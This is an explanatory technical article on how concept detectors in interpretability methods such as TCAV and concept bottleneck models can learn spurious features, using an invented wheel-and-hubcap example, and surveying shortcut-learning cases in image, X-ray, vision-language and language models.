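# Spurious correlations in concept definitions: how a wheel detector can learn hubcaps

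## How a concept detector is made, and where the hubcap comes in

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "car", through a long series of numerical steps. People can't interpret the numbers in between just by looking at them. One popular way to find out what a network relies on is to test whether a particular concept, meaning a property a person can name, such as "wheel", "striped" or "harmful request", matters to its output. An auditor (anyone who examines a trained network) picks a concept, trains a small detector for it on the network's internal numbers, and then uses the detector to run the test. The test depends on the detector having learned the concept the auditor had in mind.

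Suppose an auditor wants a detector for the concept "wheel". The auditor trains it to distinguish 100 photographs of car wheels from 100 random photographs, then tests it on held-out photographs, which were not used in training. It gets nearly all of them right, but it rejects a wagon wheel with wooden spokes and accepts a hubcap hanging on a garage wall. The auditor then notices that 95 of the 100 wheels in the training photographs have a hubcap, the decorative disc that covers the hub and often the whole face of a wheel. The detector learned hubcaps, or mostly hubcaps, so the auditor's findings about "wheels" are really about something else. There seems to be no published experiment that does this with wheels and hubcaps. The example is an illustration, and the numbers attached to it below are invented.

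### From photographs to a direction

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, whose entries are the layer's activations. A layer with m units turns each photograph x into a point f(x) in a space of m dimensions, where m is usually in the hundreds or thousands. Photographs that the network treats alike tend to lie near each other in that space, so a concept may correspond to a direction in it.

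Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into the method that most later work uses or criticises. The auditor defines a concept by choosing examples of it. For one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. The auditor doesn't need to retrain the network or have its training images, and can test for concepts that nobody had thought of when building it. But the example images are the detector's only definition of the concept.

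The detector itself is usually a linear classifier. It has one weight per activation, collected in a vector v, and a constant b, and it answers "wheel" when

v · f(x) + b > 0.

The boundary between "wheel" and "not wheel" is then a flat surface in activation space, and v is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the wheel side. Scaled to length 1, v is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The classifier rarely separates the two sets of examples perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy of such classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent.

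An example with two activations shows how hubcaps can enter a wheel CAV. One unit, the rim unit, responds to a rim and disc that could carry a vehicle, and another, the cap unit, responds to hubcaps. The 100 wheel photographs average 4 on the rim unit and 5 on the cap unit, and the random photographs average 1 on both. A simple way to find a CAV is to subtract the random averages from the wheel averages, which gives (3, 4), and divide by the length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). A typical wheel photograph then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and a typical random photograph scores 1.4. The threshold goes halfway between them, at 3.9.

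The wagon wheel, with activations (4, 1), scores 3.2 and fails. The hubcap on the wall, with activations (1, 5), scores 4.6 and passes. The calculation is working correctly when it gives the cap unit more weight than the rim unit, because the cap unit separates the two piles by a wider margin.

### The TCAV score

A detector that finds wheels in a layer shows only that the information is there. Whether the network does anything with it is a separate matter, and Kim and colleagues test it by nudging. Write h for the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into the score for a class, say "car". Move the activations of a car photograph a tiny step along the CAV and see whether the "car" score goes up or down. The rate of change is

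S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where ∇h, the gradient, lists how strongly the "car" score reacts to each activation. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of car photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of car photographs).

Suppose a network does use wheels, and its gradients for the rim and cap units on four car photographs are (1, 0.5), (1, −1), (1, −2) and (2, −2). The rim unit pushes the "car" score up in every photograph, while the cap unit mostly pushes it down. Along the CAV (0.6, 0.8), the four rates of change are 1.0, −0.2, −1.0 and −0.4, so the TCAV score is 0.25. An auditor relying on that score will report that wheels tend to count against "car". If the auditor then collects new concept images in which hubcaps are as common among the random photographs as among the wheels, the averages might be (4, 3) for the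 wheels and (1, 3) for the random photographs. The CAV then becomes (1, 0), and the TCAV score rises to 1.00 with the same network and car photographs.

Kim and colleagues knew that a CAV can be meaningless, since even a random set of images yields one. To guard against this, they train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and keep the result only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This filters out directions that come from noise, but it does little about hubcaps, because only the random images change between runs. The same 100 wheel images, 95 of them with hubcaps, are used to train all 500 detectors, so the hubcap bias is consistent across runs and passes the test.

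With suitable concept images, the method can work well. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written across each picture, and varied how often the word matched the object. Each network could learn the object, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions gave a rough measure of how much it relied on the object. The TCAV scores closely matched that measure. For cabs, the networks used the object more than the caption no matter how often the captions were wrong, while for cucumbers the balance varied. To make concept images for "caption", the researchers scrambled all the other pixels, so a caption detector could not learn the object instead. This matters for hubcaps because few auditors working with real photographs can scramble everything except the concept.

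They also suggested checking a CAV by eye, using it to sort unrelated pictures by their similarity to the concept. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, apparently because the CAV had learned suits and ties from the pictures of executives.

Some networks have their concept detectors built in. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept bottleneck model as one of the form f(g(x)), where g predicts a set of named concepts from the input and f predicts the label from those concepts alone. One model in the paper grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can overwrite that value and see how the grade changes. This correction makes sense only if the value labelled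 "bone spur" tracks bone spurs, but g, like any other detector, can learn a correlated feature instead, as a wheel detector can learn hubcaps. Bottleneck models also have a related problem called leakage, in which the concept values carry extra information that f comes to depend on. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists leakage as a reason to doubt both the explanations and the corrections.

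### Two faults that look alike

Hubcaps can enter an audit of "wheel" through the network's training images or through the auditor's concept images. The training images may have led the network itself to rely on hubcaps, as many well-known classifiers have relied on the wrong feature, and fixing that requires retraining the network. The concept images may have led the detector to respond to hubcaps, whether or not the network relies on them. The auditor can fix that by collecting better concept images, which might take an afternoon.

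The table covers the pure cases, in which the network uses either wheels or hubcaps to recognise cars, the detector responds to only one of the two, and the wheel and hubcap directions are at right angles.

| Network relies on | Detector responds to | TCAV score for "wheel" | Where the auditor goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Wheels | High | Nowhere: the network does use wheels |
| Hubcaps | Wheels | No clear effect | Rightly reports that the network does not use wheels, but may wrongly infer that it has no shortcut; nobody has tested "hubcap" |
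| Wheels | Hubcaps | No clear effect | Reports that the network ignores wheels, which is false |
| Hubcaps | Hubcaps | High | Reports that the network uses wheels, which is false; it will fail on cars with bare wheels |

The last row is probably the worst case, because an auditor who expected the network to use wheels gets the expected answer and has no reason to look further. Real detectors usually respond to a mixture of wheels and hubcaps, as in the numerical example, so the size of the error varies.

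Some experimental evidence supports the rows in which something fails. For a sound detector and a faulty network, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports on networks that estimate bone age but rely on a planted signal (a tag, a stripe or a blur). TCAV could expose the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them by name, but it struggled with the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary concepts, the faulty networks looked much like normal ones. Similarly, a good wheel detector won't help an auditor discover that a network relies on hubcaps if the auditor never thinks to test for them.

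The cleanest evidence for the faulty detector comes from *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained ten skin-cancer classifiers on photographs of skin lesions, adding an artificial microscope lens to between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures, depending on the classifier. The classifier trained without any lenses cannot have learned to rely on them, so the correct importance for the lens was zero. The researchers audited this classifier with nine sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear detector assigned to the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent of the total over 18 candidate concepts and classes. The researchers' own method, which divides a layer's variance among all the concepts and the diagnosis at once, assigned the lens less than 1 per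 cent throughout.

A further test in the same study comes close to the bottom row of the table. The classifier did rely on the lens, and the auditing images contained a timestamp that had never appeared in training but often accompanied the lens. The linear detector wrongly attributed importance to the timestamp, and attributed more the more often the two appeared together. The results for CAVs are harder to interpret. In the clean classifier their scores stayed high but fluctuated, and one version's score for the timestamp varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent from one image set to the next. That looks like instability as much as confusion between two features, so the linear detector's results are better evidence for the hubcap mechanism.

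Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, that different sets of labelled images led to very different explanations of the same model. Since the model didn't change, the differences must have come from the auditor's choice of images.

### Why held-out accuracy catches neither fault

Examples are confounded when the concept and a spurious feature occur together so often that their effects are hard to separate. The wheel photographs are badly confounded, and so are any test photographs from the same source. Suppose one of the 100 random photographs shows a loose hubcap and none shows a wheel. A detector that responds only to hubcaps gets 95 of the wheels and 99 of the random photographs right, so its accuracy is 97 per cent. On a crossed test set, with equal numbers of wheels with hubcaps, wheels without hubcaps, hubcaps without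 wheels, and pictures with neither, its accuracy drops to 50 per cent, no better than chance. The network's own test accuracy has the same problem. A network that recognises hubcaps will appear to recognise cars if the cars in its test photographs have hubcaps as often as those in its training photographs.

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) distinguishes two ways a concept detector can fail. If a layer contains no linear trace of the concept, the detector performs badly and the failure is obvious. The failure is harder to notice when the detector learns something that often appears with the concept, because it still scores well. Koh and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that a model that learned spurious correlations can keep a high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

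Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that the problem goes deeper than skewed test sets. Let T be 1 if a picture contains the concept and 0 if not, and let N do the same for the companion. Compare two detectors with the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1.

With α = 0.8, a wheel with a hubcap scores 1.8 on s₂, a bare wheel 1, a loose hubcap 0.8, and a picture with neither 0. Every picture with a wheel still outranks every picture without one. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one), is therefore 1 for both detectors, and it would be 1 on a crossed test set too. But taking the hubcap off a wheel lowers s₂ by 0.8, nearly as much as taking away the wheel. The difference between the detectors shows up in how much the score changes when the hubcap changes and the wheel stays fixed.

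So an auditor needs to know more than how often a detector is right. Concept purity is the degree to which a detector responds to its concept and to nothing else. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, trained two bottleneck models on a toy dataset with three independent concepts. The models were almost equally accurate, but the concept outputs of one were far more correlated with each other than those of the other. To measure this they proposed the oracle impurity score. For k concepts, let π be the table whose entry (i, j) is the AUROC with which one can predict concept j from the model's output for concept i, and let π* be the same table worked out from the true labels. Then

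impurity = 2 ‖π − π*‖ / k,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 0 means that the outputs reveal exactly as much about other concepts as the true labels do, and 1 is the maximum.

Researchers still use the impurity score, for instance in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). It is sensible for avoiding penalising a model for correlations that exist in the world, but unsuitable for detecting that a wheel detector has learned hubcaps. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) notes that if two concepts correlate strongly in the dataset and the detectors reproduce that correlation, the measured impurity is low. In our invented example of 200 photographs, if the two concepts are "wheel" and "hubcap", the hubcap detector is flawless, and the "wheel" detector responds only to hubcaps, the impurity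 score is about 0.04. The "wheel" detector is rated almost pure despite having learned the wrong thing, because the label "wheel" already predicts hubcaps nearly perfectly in those photographs.

### When the hubcap belongs to the wheel

It is not entirely obvious whether a hubcap is part of the concept of a wheel. So far we have treated it as a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the concept in the examples but is not part of it.

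Statistics can't settle whether the correlation between hubcaps and wheels is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a correlation spurious if it is coincidental or confounded by an external variable. This definition fits hubcaps poorly, because they are made to attach to wheels and so don't appear there by coincidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use a criterion that suits detectors better, in which a feature is spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Hubcaps meet this criterion because a wheel without one is still a wheel, whereas a wheel without its rim is not. Someone still has to decide what counts as a wheel after a part is removed.

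Reference works differ on what counts as a wheel. WordNet's *wheel*, an entry in a large lexical database of English, defines it as a circular frame with spokes, or a solid disc, that can turn on an axle, and lists wagon wheels, potter's wheels and roulette wheels among its kinds. BEHAVIOR's *car_wheel.n.01*, from an object catalogue at Stanford, defines a car wheel as "a wheel that has a tire and rim and hubcap". The United Nations' *Regulation No. 124* (2007), which covers replacement wheels for passenger cars, defines a wheel as the load-carrying part between the tyre and the axle, usually a rim and a disc. This definition excludes the tyre and does not mention hubcaps. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 458/2011* (2011) uses a separate word, "unit", for a wheel with its tyre on.

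Whether the detector from the opening is right depends on the definition. It is wrong to reject the wagon wheel under WordNet's definition but right to do so under the Stanford one, where it would also be right to reject a car wheel whose hubcap has fallen off. An auditor who follows the UN regulation has a further problem, because the tyre is then as spurious as the hubcap, and almost every photograph of a car wheel also shows a tyre. Even if a wheel must have a hubcap, a hubcap alone is not a wheel, so the detector's only mistake under every definition is classifying the hubcap on the garage wall as one.

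Researchers in machine learning mostly decide such cases by purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to carry over to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is one a person would not use (53). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends.

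That seems right for concept detectors, except that the photographs have to match the auditor's definition of "wheel". A linear classifier learns whatever best separates the photographs with wheels from those without, regardless of what the auditor meant. If "wheel" means a car wheel as it leaves the showroom, the wheels in the examples can keep their hubcaps, but the photographs without wheels should include a few loose hubcaps. If it means anything round that turns on an axle and bears a load, the examples also need to include wagon wheels and bare rims.

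## Dumbbells with arms and horses with copyright tags: classifiers that learned the wrong feature

A network that classifies whole pictures can learn an incidental feature just as a concept detector can. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a shortcut as a rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming able to count. Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

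The cases that follow concern the network itself. No auditor's concept images played any part in them.

### An arm with every dumbbell

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, described a way to draw what a network has learned about a class. The method starts with random noise and changes the pixels little by little, each time in a direction that raises the network's score for, say, "dumbbell". TCAV's nudges work on a similar principle, but here nobody chooses the direction in advance. The method requires only that neighbouring pixels be correlated, as they are in real photographs.

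The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

That was a guess, since the post includes no count of arms in the training images and no test on a dumbbell lying on the floor. The pictures are good evidence that an arm raised the "dumbbell" score, but they don't show whether the network needed an arm to recognize a dumbbell. An arm might add only a little to a score that was already high enough.

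### A copyright tag on the horses

The evidence about horses is firmer, because the researchers both removed the copyright tag and added it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises local patterns of light and dark in eight areas of the picture (the whole, three strips and four quarters) and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of ranking) of 81.6 per cent for the deep network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector model.

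To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through a classifier and divides its score f(x) among the pixels, so that the shares add up to the score:

f(x) = Σ Rₚ,

where Rₚ is the share of pixel p. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. On one horse picture, the deep network's heatmap picked out the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was strongest in the bottom left corner, over a copyright tag. When the researchers erased the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, and the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

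The benchmark's pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures there very often carried a watermark, which the organisers and entrants overlooked for years. They had no reason to suspect a problem from the test accuracy, because the test pictures had the watermark too and "horse" was one of the Fisher vector model's best classes.

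Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, far fewer than the 95 per cent of wheels with hubcaps in the invented example. The tag was still an excellent clue because it was distinctive of horses. An auditor checking a set of concept images for spurious features therefore needs to ask how often each feature appears without the concept, as well as with it. A feature found in 20 out of 100 wheel photographs, and in no photographs without wheels, could make a wheel detector much less reliable.

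Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why only one of the classifiers relied on the tag. The Fisher vector model had separate inputs for each area of the picture, which made it easy to put weight on one corner. The deep network had also trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and so already had useful features for recognising animals. The Fisher vector model also recognised boats largely by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

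### The hospital in the X-ray

Some skin-cancer classifiers have learned to respond to surgical ink, and some chest X-ray classifiers have learned to recognise the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

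The figure of 0.931 is misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training images. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUROC compares in the combined test set, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without it is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861.

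A separate network, trained to recognise hospitals, correctly identified the source of 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of those from Mount Sinai. This proves that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would probably not have helped much, because in a typical NIH image about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

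The researchers could not remove signs of the hospital from the images, so they broke the link between hospital and pneumonia. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
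|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it had trained on. Unequal rates improved its score at those hospitals but not in Indiana. The decline in the last column is less certain than the rise in the column before it, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

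Training at a single hospital does not entirely remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia appeared in 41.1 per cent of ward images and 32.8 per cent of emergency images. A network could identify which of the two departments an image came from every time.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, followed this up with four public X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital, then tested both networks at both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Training on both hospitals lowered that accuracy in 43 per cent of cases. In 79 per cent of those cases, accuracy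 rose on images that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell on the rest, as expected if the network had learned that shortcut. Making the disease rates equal at the two hospitals often helped, but not always.

Other X-ray models have transferred to new hospitals more successfully. *CheXternal* (2021) reports that eight models trained at Stanford did about as well as radiologists, or better, on 420 X-rays from another institution. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested two networks trained at NIH. The better one's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. But the thresholds for reporting a finding transferred badly, and the same network caught 42 per cent of oedema cases at NIH but under 1 per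 cent at Stanford.

These results are compatible with those of Zech and colleagues. The networks in both studies learned from one hospital, so the hospital's identity could not help them predict disease. Zech and colleagues' own single-hospital networks did not do significantly worse in Indiana either. The danger the team found was greatest when developers pooled data from hospitals with very different disease rates.

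### Vision-language models and language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. They learn from much larger and more varied data than the classifiers above, so accidental correlations might cancel out. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SpuriVerse, to test whether they do.

The researchers began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 whose errors a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers kept 194. For instance, an umbrella may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy when the picture shows sunlight. For each question, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage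 points or more. This left 124 types of spurious correlation. Each has its original picture and the ten generated images that contain the feature, which makes 1,364 questions in all.

On the original pictures, all 15 of the tested models scored below the 40.7 per cent expected from random guessing. The best two reached 37.9 per cent and GPT-4o reached 15.3. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent. GPT-4o's score is low partly because the questions came from its own mistakes. The other models' scores are more informative. Random errors would produce scores near chance, so scores below it suggest that different models tend to choose the same wrong answers. On the generated images, the best score was 51.5 per cent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

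Warning the models in the prompt about spurious features helped somewhat, and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) helped much more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that models owe part of their ordinary performance to shortcuts. But the model may only have learned to distrust obvious answers, since the most obvious answer was wrong in every fine-tuning example and is usually right on ordinary questions. Mixing in ordinary examples reduced both the gain and the loss, with accuracies of 64.8 per cent on the original pictures and 74.5 per cent on ordinary questions, which fits either explanation.

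In text, the incidental feature can be grammar. For *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on sentences linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own sequence of parts of speech, so a model could identify the subject from the grammar alone. The largest model completed 94 per cent of the sentences correctly in the subject's usual pattern, but only 40 per cent when the researchers put the same names into another subject's pattern. When they kept the usual pattern, accuracy was still 93 per cent with key words replaced by their opposites, but fell to 13 per cent with random words. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of this experiment.

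The evidence about released models is weaker. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short texts, it scored 69 per cent on prompts reworded with synonyms if the underlying pattern counted as familiar, and 36 per cent if it did not. Shaib and colleagues call these results speculative because they cannot confirm that GPT-4o was trained on the dataset that supplied the patterns. They also counted a pattern as familiar for a given question if the model had answered correctly with it, so some gap would appear even if grammar had no effect. The controlled experiment with OLMo-2 does not have this flaw. Shaib and colleagues also report that unfamiliar patterns can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

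### How people found the faults

In most of these cases, someone either suspected the feature beforehand or found it by chance. Zech and colleagues set out to test whether hospitals mattered. The arms turned up in pictures that the Google engineers had made to see what a network had learned, and the copyright tag was found because a heatmap highlighted a corner where anyone could read it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) points out that searching a model's outputs for regularities depends heavily on what the auditor can recognise by eye. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's system stored its X-rays with light and dark reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand.

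Testing at a new hospital is useful, but it can miss a shortcut that exists in both places, as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns. Heatmaps are also less dependable than the horse case might suggest. Chapagai and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings at Stanford. Their better network's heatmap peaked inside the outline for 57.5 per cent of the findings, while points marked by radiologists fell inside it for 88.8 per cent. Combining the heatmaps with the model's confidence did not noticeably help detect wrong answers.

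That study looked for individual errors, however, and a fault that recurs in many pictures is easier to find. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a computer to group each class's heatmaps by similarity. For the Fisher vector model's horses, this produced one group centred on horses and riders, one on hurdles, and two on the copyright tag (one for upright pictures and one for wide ones). For the deep network's aeroplanes, it revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square pictures, so they had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the edge, which for aeroplanes were usually blue sky. The network had learned to treat this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed strongly when they padded the pictures differently.

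Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to test for shortcuts without first guessing what they are. They shuffle the pixels within every image, which destroys all anatomy, and train a network on the result. An AUROC above 0.5 means that the network is using something other than anatomy, such as overall brightness. Across their datasets, which also included heart recordings and clinical notes, the average was 0.73. The networks trained on shuffled data averaged only 0.52 on shuffled data from other sources, so most of what they had learned did not transfer. This suggests that little of it was real medical information, although brightness might carry some.

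Neither of these checks suits the wheel detector well. A hubcap is a shape, so shuffling the pixels would destroy it along with the wheel. Grouping heatmaps works best when the spurious feature is away from the object in the picture, like the tag in the corner or the padding at the edge. A hubcap often covers the whole face of the wheel, so a heatmap for a hubcap detector would look much like one for a wheel detector. To notice the error, the auditor would probably have to suspect hubcaps already.

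## Why a detector prefers the hubcap: a two-feature model

The detector in the first worked example was a difference of two averages, and it gave more weight to the hubcap because the hubcap averages were further apart. Many concept detectors are trained with a more careful procedure, which searches for a boundary that puts every training photograph on the correct side. In the simplest case, including a single bare wheel among the examples is enough for this procedure to produce a detector that doesn't use hubcaps at all. In more realistic conditions, the detector often still relies on hubcaps, and a model with two features shows why.

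### The smallest weights that work

Suppose each photograph produces two activations. The wheel signal is 1 if there is a wheel and −1 if not, and the hubcap signal is 5 or −5 in the same way. Every positive example shows a wheel with a hubcap, (1, 5), and every negative example shows neither, (−1, −5). The detector has two weights, v = (v₁, v₂), and no constant, and it answers "wheel" when v · x > 0. Let y be 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The training procedure then chooses the v that solves

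minimise v₁² + v₂², subject to y (v · x) ≥ 1 for every photograph.

The quantity y (v · x) is the photograph's margin, which is positive when the detector is right. The solution is called the max-margin classifier because the smallest weights leave the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest photograph. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) points out that logistic regression, a common way to train linear detectors, approaches the same solution if a boundary can separate the examples perfectly and the penalty on large weights is close to zero.

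The negatives mirror the positives, so all the photographs impose the same condition, v₁ + 5v₂ ≥ 1. Three detectors that meet it are:

| Weights (wheel, hubcap) | Squared length | Score: wheel with hubcap | Score: bare wheel | Score: loose hubcap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1/5) | 1/25 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 5)/26 | 1/26 | 1 | −24/26 | 24/26 |

The last detector is the solution. It gets 25/26 of an ordinary wheel's score from the hubcap, so it rejects bare wheels and accepts loose hubcaps. The auditor wanted the first detector, which classifies the training photographs just as well but has a squared length 26 times as large.

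This all assumes that the hubcap signal is the larger one. There is some reason to expect larger signals from features that are easy to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Teaching it the hard fact first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The bias appeared in several kinds of network, though some combinations of design and task reversed it. A hubcap may well be easier to compute than a rim that could carry a vehicle, but nobody seems to have tested this.

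### One bare wheel

Adding one photograph of a wheel without a hubcap, (1, −5), imposes a second condition, v₁ − 5v₂ ≥ 1. Summing the two conditions gives v₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0). The detector then ignores hubcaps, even if the other photographs include a million wheels with hubcaps.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, treat this result as a puzzle. In their version, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, and a few exceptions should make a max-margin classifier ignore the background. Real classifiers rely on backgrounds anyway, even when the animal's shape is enough to identify it.

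The detector relies on the hubcap partly because training stops too early. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts by moving the weights towards the average of y times x. If 5 per cent of the wheels lack hubcaps, and the negatives again mirror the positives, that average is (1, 4.5), which is also the direction of a difference-of-means CAV. Later steps correct this, but very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious feature's contribution, relative to the real one's, shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it therefore requires squaring the training time. To test whether this matters in neural networks, they copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies leave the max-margin solution unchanged, but the networks trained on them relied more on the spurious feature.

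*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this bias in a similar two-feature model:

βₛ (2α − 1) > β_c,

where βₛ and β_c are the sizes of the spurious and real signals and α is the share of examples in which they agree. With signals of 5 and 1, the bias sets in once hubcaps and wheels agree in more than 60 per cent of the photographs.

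### Memorising the exception

The other part of the explanation would remain even if training never stopped. A real layer has far more than two activations, and every photograph has quirks that no other photograph shares. Give the bare wheel one such quirk, a third activation of 20 that is zero for all the ordinary wheels. The two conditions become

v₁ + 5v₂ ≥ 1 and v₁ − 5v₂ + 20v₃ ≥ 1.

The wheel-only detector, (1, 0, 0), still meets these conditions, with a squared length of 1. The smallest weights that meet them are (1, 4, 2)/21, with a squared length of only 1/21, because memorising one exception takes far less weight than giving up the hubcap. The detector with these weights gets every training photograph right, including the bare wheel, which it recognises by its quirk. But the hubcap supplies 20/21 of an ordinary wheel's score, and a new bare wheel, which doesn't have the quirk, scores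 −19/21.

A few more exceptions don't help much. With k bare wheels, each with its own quirk of size 20, the weights on wheel and hubcap are (k + 4, 20)/(k + 104), and a new bare wheel scores

(k − 96)/(k + 104).

The opening example had five bare wheels among its 100 wheel photographs. With k = 5, a bare wheel's score is −91/109, and the detector rejects bare wheels until 97 of the 100 are bare. That threshold is too high because the ordinary wheels in this version have no quirks. If each of the 100 wheel photographs has its own quirk of size 20, the detector begins to accept new bare wheels once 37 are bare, and the hubcap's weight is exactly zero at 50.

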